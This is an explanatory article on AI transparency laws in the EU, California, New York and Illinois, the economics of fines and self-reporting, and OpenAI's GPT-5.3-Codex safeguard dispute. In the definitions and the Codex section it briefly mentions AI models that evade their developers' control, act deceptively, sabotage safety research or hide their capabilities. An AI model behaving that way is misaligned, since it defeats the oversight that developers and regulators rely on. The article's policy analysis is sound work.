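# Transparency obligations for AI companies and the enforcement of safety rules

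## What AI companies must disclose, to whom, and under which laws

Transparency obligations for AI companies are legal duties to publish, or give to an authority, information about how they build, test and supervise their AI models. The European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have enacted such duties for the companies that train the most capable models. The state laws require each company to write its own safety rules, follow them and report on the results, but do not set how safe a model must be. A state can seek a fine if a company fails to meet any of these requirements. Much of the debate about these laws is over whether a state could enforce such fines if companies did not have to report.

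A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. To make this measurable, all three states count a model as frontier if its developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it, including later fine-tuning. The *developer* is the company that trains the model or starts to train it. A *large developer* is a developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Californian statute, contains these definitions, and the other two states use nearly the same words. The EU AI Act's nearest equivalent to a frontier model is a general-purpose model "with systemic risk", a status that EU law presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

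A *safety framework* is a developer's standing document on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework has to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards that apply at those thresholds, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of models that the company runs only internally. A *model report* describes a single model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. SB 53 calls the published version a "transparency report", and a company may include it in the longer document that the industry calls a system card or model card.

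Under the state laws, both documents deal with "catastrophic risk", defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harms such as biased hiring decisions.

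People often use "transparency" for four different arrangements. Suppose a developer tests whether its new model can help someone make a pathogen. Publishing a paragraph on the result is disclosure. Sending a summary to a state agency by a legal deadline is reporting. Letting an outsider read the test logs or query the model is access. In an audit, an independent party uses such access to judge whether the company did what it promised in its framework, and signs a conclusion.

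### Who receives the information

The public can read the framework and the model report, except for redacted parts. Readers can compare different companies' tests, and they can compare a framework with its earlier version, because a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Members of the public can also report an incident to the state, but they cannot sue for a breach. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (also known as SB 315) both rule out a private right of action, and in California only the Attorney General can bring a penalty case.

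Regulators receive more information than the public, though perhaps less than one would expect. In California, developers report critical safety incidents, a term each law defines for itself, to the Office of Emergency Services. Large developers also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. Both kinds of document are exempt from public-records requests, though the office may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government. SB 53 does not empower the office to demand the test records behind a summary. New York's regulator, a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models,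 has the strongest powers of the three, because the Commission can demand documents and obtain access to a model to run its own evaluation.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires a company to hire an independent auditor. The company must give the auditor unredacted versions of everything it published under the act, along with anything else the audit reasonably requires. The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied", but cannot impose fines. The company publishes the report and sends it to the state, with redactions in both cases, so the Attorney General, who would have to bring a case, has less information than the auditor.

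A court decides whether a breach occurred and sets the penalty. In all three states, a large developer can face a civil penalty for a missing or deficient document, a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework, an unreported incident, or a failure to follow its own framework. Illinois also penalizes skipping the audit. The duty to follow one's own framework differs from the others because the company drafted the rule that the judge applies. To rule on it, a judge needs to know what the company promised and what it did. The promise is published, but the evidence of conduct is mostly in the company's own files.

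### The laws compared

Secondary accounts disagree on some penalties and dates. The enacted texts give the following.

| Law | Whom it binds | What they owe | Applies from | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Technical documentation for authorities on request; information for firms building on the model; copyright policy; public training-data summary | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) |
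| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Evaluations, risk mitigation, cybersecurity; serious-incident reports | As above | European Commission | As above |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; most duties fall on large ones | Framework; model report at release; summaries on internal use; incident reports within 15 days | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
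| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Public documentation of training data | 1 January 2026 | None named in the act | None in the act |
| New York RAISE Act | As SB 53 | As SB 53, plus registration; incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; state office for registration | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for registration failures |
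| Illinois SB 315 | As SB 53 | As New York, plus a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Attorney General; emergency management agency for registration | As New York |

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, with no higher tier for repeat breaches. Some summaries give $10 million for repeat breaches, probably because of an earlier version of the bill. A bill analysis by the California Legislature lists a cut from $10 million to $1 million among the final amendments. Accounts of New York's RAISE Act from 2025 are also out of date, because the state amended the law before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment cut the penalty caps from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million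 and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. It also replaced a test based on computing with California's revenue threshold.

Unlike the other American laws, AB 2013 has no computing or revenue threshold, so it applies to far more companies, and it covers only training data. It doesn't specify an enforcer or a penalty, so a case would probably have to be brought under California's general law on unfair competition.

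All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must publish a basic model report and report critical safety incidents, but in all three states the main civil penalty applies only to *large* developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model and fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it. This gap has limited practical effect as long as few companies with revenue below $500 million can afford to train a frontier model.

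The American caps are low for the companies that do face fines. One million dollars is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely counts as large, and a much smaller share for the biggest companies. The EU cap rises with revenue. Fines for multiple violations can add up, but the state statutes leave open how to count violations.

The frontier AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois mostly follow the same template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also finds a shared core template, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork of state laws. The three laws share definitions and the ten topics a framework must cover, although New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, and California requires it only to describe the company's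 approach. The laws differ more on incident deadlines, registration and the audit that Illinois requires. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) therefore advises developers that a compliance programme built for California and New York should need only modest changes for Illinois until the audit duty begins.

### From SB 1047 to "trust but verify"

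California's first attempt was much stricter. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener sponsored in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the bill's terms: safety protocols and a full shutdown capability before training began, yearly independent audits, incident reports within 72 hours, and penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach with a firmer empirical basis. A state working group of experts then wrote the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which introduced the phrase "trust but verify". As Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, the state trusts companies to design their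 own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, because they hold most of the technical expertise, and public bodies check their claims. The approach is partly meant to gather evidence for later laws.

SB 53, as enacted, relies more on trusting AI companies than on verifying what they disclose. The final law dropped an earlier version's audit requirement, which would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Late amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and ended the requirement to publish risk assessments of internally used models. Companies instead give the state confidential summaries of those assessments. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues support the law but concede that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Illinois adopted an audit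 requirement less than a year after SB 53 became law.

### The White House Accord and federal law

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says part of it tells the companies to police themselves. According to the text quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026), each company commits to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works, have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same thing, and make a committee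 of independent board members responsible for getting problems fixed.

On paper, the outside assessment goes further than anything California or New York requires. But the auditor's findings go to the company's board, and companies do not have to publish them or report them to a regulator. The commitments set no deadline or penalty, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories agreed on neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. An outsider would have trouble finding out whether a company had kept its word. State law may still give the promise some legal force. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that claimed to have completed an audit it never commissioned could arguably be violating that ban, though no court has ruled on the question.

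An executive order of June 2026 also lets federal officials vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). The framework for these voluntary reviews was still not public in September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it.

Congress has not passed a statute that replaces the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, according to the National Law Review. An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge state laws in court, but it cannot repeal them. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July 2026, he complained that Congress and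 the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. *The Great American AI Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, is a discussion draft released for comment and has no legal force. The accord's signatories wrote that as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

The state laws already allow for a federal replacement. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. California and New York may also let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard also requires equivalent independent audits. The accord would not qualify in any of the three states because it does not require incident reporting.

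## Why a fine depends on reporting: the argument and its limits

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all back their disclosure duties with fines. One defence of these duties is that the fines would be useless without them, because a state cannot punish a breach it never finds out about. The argument has four steps.

1. A fine deters a company only through the expected penalty, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance that the company has to pay it.
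2. That chance depends on whether someone detects the breach and proves it.
3. The evidence of a breach, such as test logs and records of which safeguards were running, is inside the company.
4. So unless the law makes the company report, in a form that others can check and a court can punish, detection is too rare for the fine to work.

The idea that a fine works through its expected value comes from the economics of crime. The claim about where the evidence lies is close to the reasoning behind California's "trust but verify" approach, which leaves risk management to the companies. Regulators elsewhere use similar arrangements for practical reasons. Mu, Rubin and Zou note in a paper on air-pollution monitors that regulators with a lot to monitor commonly ask those they regulate to monitor themselves. The word "cannot" makes a stronger claim than this. Economists who have modelled self-reporting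 argue that it makes enforcement cheaper, which is much easier to defend.

Meehan (2023), in *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability*, responds to a US Senate hearing at which senators and witnesses called for transparency from AI companies. She objects that people often don't know what information they want or lack the background to use it, that companies can bury important details in fine print, and that disclosure rules favour large firms that can afford to comply. In her view, a transparency law needs a funded agency, audits by independent researchers, and substantial fines for companies and their leaders. Graham, in *Disclosure Dilemmas*, adds that disclosure rules can take years or decades to work. The US securities laws of 1933 and 1934 at first didn't standardize companies' financial reports or cover railroads and banks. They improved because investors supported their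 expansion, companies found the data useful, accountants and auditors acquired a stake in the system, and later crises pushed Congress to tighten it.

Both critics argue that reports are of little use without fines, or at least an agency that acts on the reports, though neither denies that fines depend on reporting. Both claims can be true, and if they are, a legislature that enacts only fines or only reporting requirements will gain little.

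### How large the fine has to be

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice. A person commits an offence if he expects to get more out of it than out of spending his time and resources on something else. For a company that cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, this becomes a short formula. Let G be what the company gains by breaking the rule, F the fine, and p the probability that it has to pay. The company complies if

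G < p × F

Suppose skipping a safeguard saves a developer $50 million. For each cap on fines, the table gives the probability of detection above which the maximum fine would deter the developer.

| Cap | Maximum fine | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | No probability is high enough |
| New York or Illinois, one later violation | $3 million | No probability is high enough |
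| EU, developer with $2 billion turnover | $60 million | 83% |
| EU, developer with $10 billion turnover | $300 million | 17% |
| EU, developer with $40 billion turnover | $1.2 billion | 4.2% |

The last row is $50 million divided by $1.2 billion (3% of $40 billion). Proving one such breach in 20 would be enough to deter the company if the regulator imposed the maximum fine. If it usually imposed a tenth of the cap, the company would need to expect detection 42% of the time.

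Better reporting would not make the fines in the two American rows large enough to deter a breach. Even if the state caught every breach, the company would pay $1 million to save $50 million. A court could fine each violation separately, but at $1 million each it would have to count more than 50 violations to outweigh the savings, or more than 200 if the company expected a one-in-four chance of paying.

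The $50 million figure is only an illustration, and the American caps work better for duties that cost less to meet. If a test that the company promised in its safety framework costs $200,000 to run, a $1 million fine deters the company from skipping it once p exceeds 20%. Publishing a document on time costs even less. The caps are therefore large enough to enforce paperwork and inexpensive tests, but too small to stop a company from dropping a safeguard that would delay a major release.

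The probability p also has two parts, which are multiplied together. *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1990) separates the chance that the authority detects an offender from the chance that it can impose a fine after investigating and prosecuting. If the authority detects one breach in ten and wins one case in three, p is about 3.3%, which is too low for even the $1.2 billion fine to deter a breach. Reporting can help with both parts, since an incident report alerts the regulator and a dated framework gives a court a written promise to compare with what the company did.

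Deterrence depends on the company's own estimate of p. Polinsky and Shavell's survey of the field, *Public Enforcement of Law* (1998), gives the example of people who take at least a year to notice that enforcement has become stricter. Extra spending on detection deters few of them until then. The first fines under the AI laws may matter because companies have little else to base an estimate on.

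### How reporting saves money, and when it stops working

The standard economic case for self-reporting is a model in Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1991). People in the model differ in how much they would gain from a harmful act, and the authority does not know who has committed it. The authority examines people at random with probability p. Each examination has a fixed cost and always reveals whether the person committed the act, and anyone who did pays a sanction s. People therefore commit the act if they would gain at least p × s.

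The authority now lets anyone who admits the act pay a smaller amount, r, for certain and avoid examination. Anyone who stays silent faces the same odds as before. If r equals p × s, an offender loses nothing by confessing, and if r is slightly lower, he gains by it. In the example in Polinsky and Shavell's survey, the fine is $1,000 and the detection probability is 10%, so silence costs $100 on average. If the fine for those who report is $99, offenders will confess and deterrence is barely weakened.

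The authority saves money because it no longer has to examine companies that confess. In an example with 100 companies, each examination costs $1 million, the detection probability is 20% and the fine is $10 million. The expected penalty is therefore $2 million, and 30 of the companies would gain more than that by breaking the rule. Without self-reporting, the authority examines 20 companies at a cost of $20 million. With self-reporting, the 30 offenders confess and pay $2 million each, and the authority examines 20% of the other 70, which is 14 companies at a cost of $14 million. The same 30 companies break the rule either way, so the state saves $6 million without losing any deterrence.

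In this example, the reports save the authority money but do not themselves make detection more likely. The authority can use the savings to examine the remaining companies more often. With its original $20 million, it could examine 20 of the 70, or 29%. That share would fall once the higher risk persuaded more companies to comply, because the authority would then have a larger group to check.

The scheme deters nobody if the authority never examines anyone. When p is zero, the expected penalty is zero however large the fine, so no company would pay anything to confess. To get confessions, the authority would have to set r at zero as well, and companies would then face no penalty whether or not they confessed. The argument for compulsory reporting is that detection depends on reports, but honest reporting also depends on the risk of detection.

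One of Kaplow and Shavell's results comes close to "cannot". If examinations are expensive enough, an authority without self-reporting does best not to enforce the rule at all, because it would have to spread its examinations over the whole population. With self-reporting, some enforcement is always worthwhile in their basic model. At a very low p, the payment for confessing is so small that nearly everyone who would gain from the act commits it and confesses, which leaves hardly anyone to examine. The result weakens once processing reports and collecting payments costs money. In the example above, the saving disappears if collecting each payment costs more than $250,000.

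The AI laws differ from the model in how they treat lies. In the version of Kaplow and Shavell's model where people choose which of several acts to report, the best scheme imposes the maximum penalty for lying and no further penalty for telling the truth, and it most often examines people who report no violation. California applies the same penalty cap to breaking a framework and to making a false statement about it, so a company faces a smaller penalty for lying than it would under the model's best scheme.

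Kaplow and Shavell also note that some people may not know what kind of act they have committed. Similarly, an AI developer that has never tested whether its model can help with a cyberattack cannot report the answer. A heavier penalty for false reports would push the developer to find out, though testing might cost more than the regulator saves.

### Detecting a breach without a report

Raising the fine is the easiest way to make up for poor detection. If an act causes $1,000 of harm, a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection and a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance both produce an expected fine of $1,000, as Polinsky and Shavell show in their survey, and the second option costs less to run. In the example of the $50 million safeguard, raising the cap from $60 million to $1.2 billion reduced the required detection probability from 83% to about 4%. A legislature could get a similar effect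 by raising fines without requiring more reports.

There are limits to this. No one can pay a fine larger than everything they own. In their earlier paper, Polinsky and Shavell point out that people who face a larger fine will probably work harder to avoid detection, so p may fall as F rises, and the expected penalty could fall too. If a minor breach already carries the maximum fine, the fine also gives a company no reason to avoid adding a serious one. Becker mentions a common view among people with judicial experience that the probability of punishment affects the number of offences more than the severity does, although he adds that none of the prominent theories explained why.

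#### Disasters and other visible harm

If a breach led to a catastrophe on the scale that the state laws define, the authorities would know of the harm without a company's report and would look for whoever caused it. Kaplow and Shavell distinguish this kind of enforcement from random examination, which regulators use when harmful acts may leave no immediate trace.

How much a visible disaster helps the authority depends on what the law punishes. Under strict liability, where a company pays for harm whether or not it was careless, the authority only has to establish the harm. Under a fault-based rule, it also has to determine what precautions the company should have taken and whether it took them, as Polinsky and Shavell explain. The state AI laws resemble the fault-based rule because they penalize a company for breaking its own framework rather than for the damage its model does. Investigators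 would therefore still need records from before the disaster. A law that charged developers for the harm could be enforced with fewer reports, but it would apply only after the harm was done, and the damage might exceed what the developer could pay.

#### Leaks and outside testing

When fines are large, the possibility of leaks can deter a company even if each employee is unlikely to report a violation. Suppose that 50 employees know about a skipped safeguard, and that each independently has a one in a thousand chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one does is about 4.9%, just above the 4.2% needed for the $1.2 billion fine to deter. If only half of such tips led to a fine, the chance of a fine, p, would drop to 2.4% and the fine would no longer deter. These numbers are invented, and employees' decisions are hardly independent, since one firm's culture and contracts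 affect all of them. Still, the example shows that a law protecting whistleblowers could partly substitute for a reporting duty, as long as the penalty is high.

Outsiders can also test a model once the company has released it. If the model readily gives instructions that the company publicly reported it would refuse to give, anyone with access can demonstrate the contradiction. Such tests reveal little about whether the company ran the pre-release evaluations it promised, and nothing about models the company uses only internally.

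#### Inspecting every company

Random examination makes sense when a regulator oversees thousands of factories or taxpayers. If there are only a dozen frontier developers, the state could inspect all of them every year for $60 million, assuming a thorough inspection costs $5 million. Inspectors might then be almost certain to detect any breach that leaves a trace in the records. Kaplow and Shavell's saving would also matter less, because the regulator could afford to examine everyone anyway.

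This is the most serious objection to the claim that fines cannot work without reporting, but it holds only if inspectors have a legal right to see the records and the company has kept them. The European Commission has such a right, but California's Office of Emergency Services does not. Inspection can replace a duty to send in reports, but not the duties to keep records and hand them over, which some people would also count as transparency obligations.

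Inspectors also have to be good at catching unsafe companies. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled AI companies that race each other to market under the supervision of licensed private regulators. Each regulator chooses whether to invest in good evaluation tools, and companies see that choice before they decide how careful to be. A company that neglects safety develops its system faster and usually wins the market, unless the regulator catches it and makes it slow down, which only a regulator that has invested can do. A company can be safe always, never, or only when its regulator has good tools. For some combinations of risk and speed advantage, a high enough detection rate moves companies from unsafe to safe development.

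This model does not require a company to report its own breach, so in principle deterrence can come entirely from outside evaluation. The penalty also matches the gain better than a capped fine does, because a company that cuts corners to save time loses time when the regulator catches it. But the modellers choose the detection rate, so the results do not show how often a real regulator would catch a reckless developer.

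### Why a company may stay silent

A company that must report its own breach must supply evidence against itself. Suppose a state fines a company $1 million for a breach and another $1 million for concealing it, with no discount for reporting. The company pays $1 million if it reports. If it stays silent, it pays $2 million if the state finds out and nothing otherwise, so silence has the lower expected cost whenever the company puts the chance of discovery below 50%.

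At a 10% chance of discovery, a company that stays silent pays $200,000 on average. To make reporting cheaper than silence, the state would have to cut the fine for companies that report to below $200,000, or raise the penalty for concealment to more than $9 million. Kaplow and Shavell observed that in practice the reductions for reporting are often modest, even where violators who stay silent are quite likely to escape detection.

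Incident reports create a weaker version of this problem. A company that has followed every rule can still have a critical safety incident, and may lose nothing by reporting it. But a company has an incentive to stay silent if an investigation of the incident would reveal that it had not maintained a safeguard it promised.

Harford (1987), in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, studied a firm that chooses both how much to pollute and how much pollution to report. The firm always pays a fine on any reported pollution above the legal limit. If the authority discovers under-reporting, the firm pays the fine it had avoided plus a separate penalty for the false report.

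Suppose the fine is $100 for each tonne above the limit. A firm that admits at least some of its excess will clean up every tonne it can remove for less than $100, and pay the fine on the rest or hide it. It does this because it can always emit one more tonne and admit it for $100, however much it hides. Heavier penalties for false reports make such a firm report more honestly but don't reduce its pollution. A higher fine for pollution does reduce it, but very probably also leads the firm to hide more. Harford therefore found some conflict between discouraging pollution and getting firms to report it honestly.

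In another of his cases, admitting a violation costs so much compared with the risk of concealing it that the firm reports pollution exactly at the legal limit while emitting more. AI developers may be closer to this case. A capability threshold in a safety framework is usually a line that a model either crosses or doesn't, and crossing it can trigger expensive safeguards or delay a release. A developer that wanted to avoid these consequences would have reason to report a result just below the threshold, and the regulator could not tell from the report alone whether it was true.

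### What happened with water and air

Few regulators have tested reporting duties by experiment, but two environmental studies come fairly close to an experiment. One is about what happened when water suppliers had to tell their customers about violations, and the other is about what polluters do on days when nobody is measuring.

The Safe Drinking Water Act sets limits for 90 contaminants in American drinking water. In 1996 Congress amended it to require suppliers to give their customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations. The first reports came out in 1999 and covered 1998. Suppliers that served 10,000 people or more had to mail the report to households. Smaller suppliers could make it available in less direct ways, and the smallest had to provide it only on request (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023).

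Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, used this difference to estimate the effect of the reports on 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. The requirement to mail reports reduced larger suppliers' total violations by 30% to 44% and their more severe health violations by 40% to 57%. Before 1998, a large supplier in the state violated the act about once every two years, according to their later summary, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, so the estimates correspond to a drop from about 0.5 violations per supplier a year to about 0.3. A follow-up by Baker and colleagues matched similar systems in national data for 1990 to 2001 and compared how their violation records changed over time. It also found that disclosure reduced health-based violations, which makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to Massachusetts.

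This is weaker support for the claim that fines depend on reporting than it first appears. The suppliers already had to monitor their water and report violations to the state, so the regulator learned nothing new from the new reports. The improvement must have come from something other than better detection. Bennear and Olmstead think political pressure is the most plausible explanation, although they did not test it directly. Customers can hardly switch to another water company, but they can complain to local officials.

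The study supports a different argument for transparency, that publishing violations can change behaviour even if the expected fine stays the same. This matters for American AI laws, whose fines are too small to deter expensive breaches. The argument may apply only partly to AI companies. Customers can leave an AI company more easily than a water supplier, but they would first have to read and understand a model report, and a developer has no local voters to answer to. The study's result is also somewhat uncertain because suppliers did the monitoring. If some became reluctant to record violations that they would have to mail to every household, recorded violations would fall without any improvement in the water.

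In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) studied the opposite situation, in which a government measures pollution itself but only some of the time. Under the Clean Air Act, many American monitors collect a sample once every six days on a public schedule. Zou used satellite data, which cover both monitored and unmonitored days, to compare the two. Air quality was significantly worse on unmonitored days. Differences between weekdays and weekends cannot explain the gap, because a six-day cycle falls on a different day of the week each time.

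The effect came from a short-term drop in pollution on monitored days, especially in high-pollution periods, when a city was more likely to break the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped cause the drop. The gaps varied widely between counties, and a summary by the American Economic Association places the largest in parts of California, Montana, southern Texas and the Midwest.

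The environmental agency's own watchdog has since reached a similar conclusion, finding that monitoring had resulted in underreported air pollution (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2025). Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026) reports that fine soot rose by about 4% when some daily monitors went offline, and by 9% on unmonitored days at sites that take a sample every third day. Nearly 36% of the sites with intermittent schedules had worse average air when their monitors were off. Chance alone would produce worse averages at some sites, so that last figure is hard to interpret by itself.

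These results mean that an average detection probability can mislead when used as p in the formula p × F. A monitor that runs every sixth day has a 17% chance of catching pollution on a random day. But a polluter who knows the schedule can tell which five days won't be measured and pollute more on those days. AI developers who knew the date of their yearly inspection would have a similar opportunity to avoid detection.

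Past behaviour may be easier to check for AI than for air pollution, because an inspector cannot go back and measure yesterday's air but may still be able to read a test log from months ago. Such logs let the inspector check behaviour on days when no one was watching, provided that the company had to keep them and could not easily change them.

The people who operate a monitor may also game it. Mu and colleagues found that a monitor in Jersey City sampled 33% less often on days when the city issued pollution alerts. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with similar signs of strategic behaviour in at least 14 metropolitan areas. The law had required monitoring in all these places. Outsiders exposed the pattern through statistical analysis, just as satellite data exposed the gap on unmonitored days.

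### How much of "cannot" survives

The claim that fines depend on reporting is defensible only in a narrower form. If a breach causes no visible harm, the regulator has no right to inspect, and insiders keep quiet, detection will probably be rare unless the law requires the company to keep and report records. The clearest examples are skipped tests and models that a company runs only internally. Even in these cases, a fine of more than a billion dollars could deter a $50 million breach if the company feared a 5% chance of paying it. When outsiders can find a breach, or inspectors can find it in the company's records, reporting makes enforcement cheaper and probably more reliable, but a state could fine companies without it.

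In the American states, the size of the fine is the more immediate obstacle to deterrence. A developer that saves $50 million by dropping a safeguard still gains $49 million after a single $1 million penalty, however complete its reports are. Better reporting could not make the fine deter a breach of that size unless California raised its cap or its courts counted the breach as many violations.

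## When a safety rule is clear enough to be broken

Even a large fine is useless if nobody can tell whether the company broke the rule. A company's report can show a court what the company did, but the court also needs to know what the rule required. Suppose a company reports that it released a new model after two days of testing, in which the model completed 40% of a set of hacking tasks. The report proves a breach if the rule requires five days of testing, or bars the release of any model that completes more than 30% of the tasks. If the rule only calls for "appropriate" testing, the court can't tell from the report whether the company complied.

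A legislature can write a safety rule in three ways. It can set an outcome, as American law does when it limits a contaminant in drinking water. A laboratory tests the water and compares the result with the limit. It can set a procedure, such as California's 15-day deadline for incident reports. The regulator establishes that the company had to report the event, then compares two dates. Or it can require the company to write its own safety promises and penalize it for breaking them. A broken promise takes more work to prove, because a court has to find the version in force at the time, decide what its words required, and compare that with what the company did.

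The state AI laws set procedures, mostly about documents and deadlines. What a company must do about a dangerous model depends almost entirely on its own promises. The EU takes a similar approach in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. As Zhu (2026) explains in *Silent Revision*, signatories must maintain a safety and security framework, assess it at least every twelve months and send each update to the AI Office within five business days.

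Besides the companies' greater expertise, lawmakers had other practical reasons to rely on promises. Gallagher wrote *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. Gallagher criticizes the laws but accepts that a bill could only pass if it worked with what the industry was already doing. Gallagher also cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who has said that SB 53's lack of prescribed methods is arguably a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

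OpenAI's changes to its cybersecurity tests support Ball's point. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced one test in April 2025, rebuilt a different one that July, and added scenarios to the first in August, November and February 2026. A statute that named the tests of April 2025 would have been out of date within months.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The approach ran into trouble within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code. OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, reserve the rating "High" in cybersecurity for models that remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

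OpenAI tested its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks with professional hacking puzzles, attacks on real web applications, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was its first model to pass the thresholds on all three. OpenAI considered passing them necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated network had no defenders who might notice an attack. It treated the model as High anyway because it could not rule out that level of capability, and wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

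Fortune (2026) reported that the framework commits OpenAI to putting safeguards in place before it releases a High model. Some, such as monitoring and restricted access to advanced functions, are meant to stop people from misusing the model. Others deal with misalignment, where the model itself acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the promised misalignment safeguards.

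OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that the misalignment safeguards apply only to a model that combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long stretches without human help. The model had not shown that ability in OpenAI's tests, and the company's internal experts agreed. OpenAI also conceded that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests.

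If the Midas Project is right that the safeguards were missing, the outcome depends on how a court reads the framework and on what the model could do.

| Reading of the framework | Model lacks long-range autonomy | Model has long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A High cyber rating is enough to require the safeguards | Breach | Breach |
| Only a High cyber rating together with long-range autonomy requires them | No breach | Breach |

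More reporting would do little to settle which of the two rows is right. OpenAI already gives the rating in the system card and, according to Gallagher, acknowledges there that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. On the stricter reading, these disclosures come close to proving a breach. On OpenAI's reading, the state would also have to show that the model had an ability that OpenAI says nobody can yet measure definitively. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI cannot prove the ability was absent, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for autonomous work. But the state normally carries the burden of proof in a penalty case, and a high benchmark score for an older model would be weak evidence.

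Several outside readers rejected OpenAI's account of the wording. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed, though their views have no legal force. The Midas Project's more damaging objection is that OpenAI put its narrower reading in the system card released with the model, when it could have clarified the framework beforehand. If a company may decide what its promise meant in the same document that reports whether it kept the promise, it can hardly ever break it. SB 53 doesn't clearly prevent this. It requires a new version of the framework and published reasons after a "material modification", but as Zhu notes, the act never defines the term, so OpenAI could call its narrower reading a clarification.

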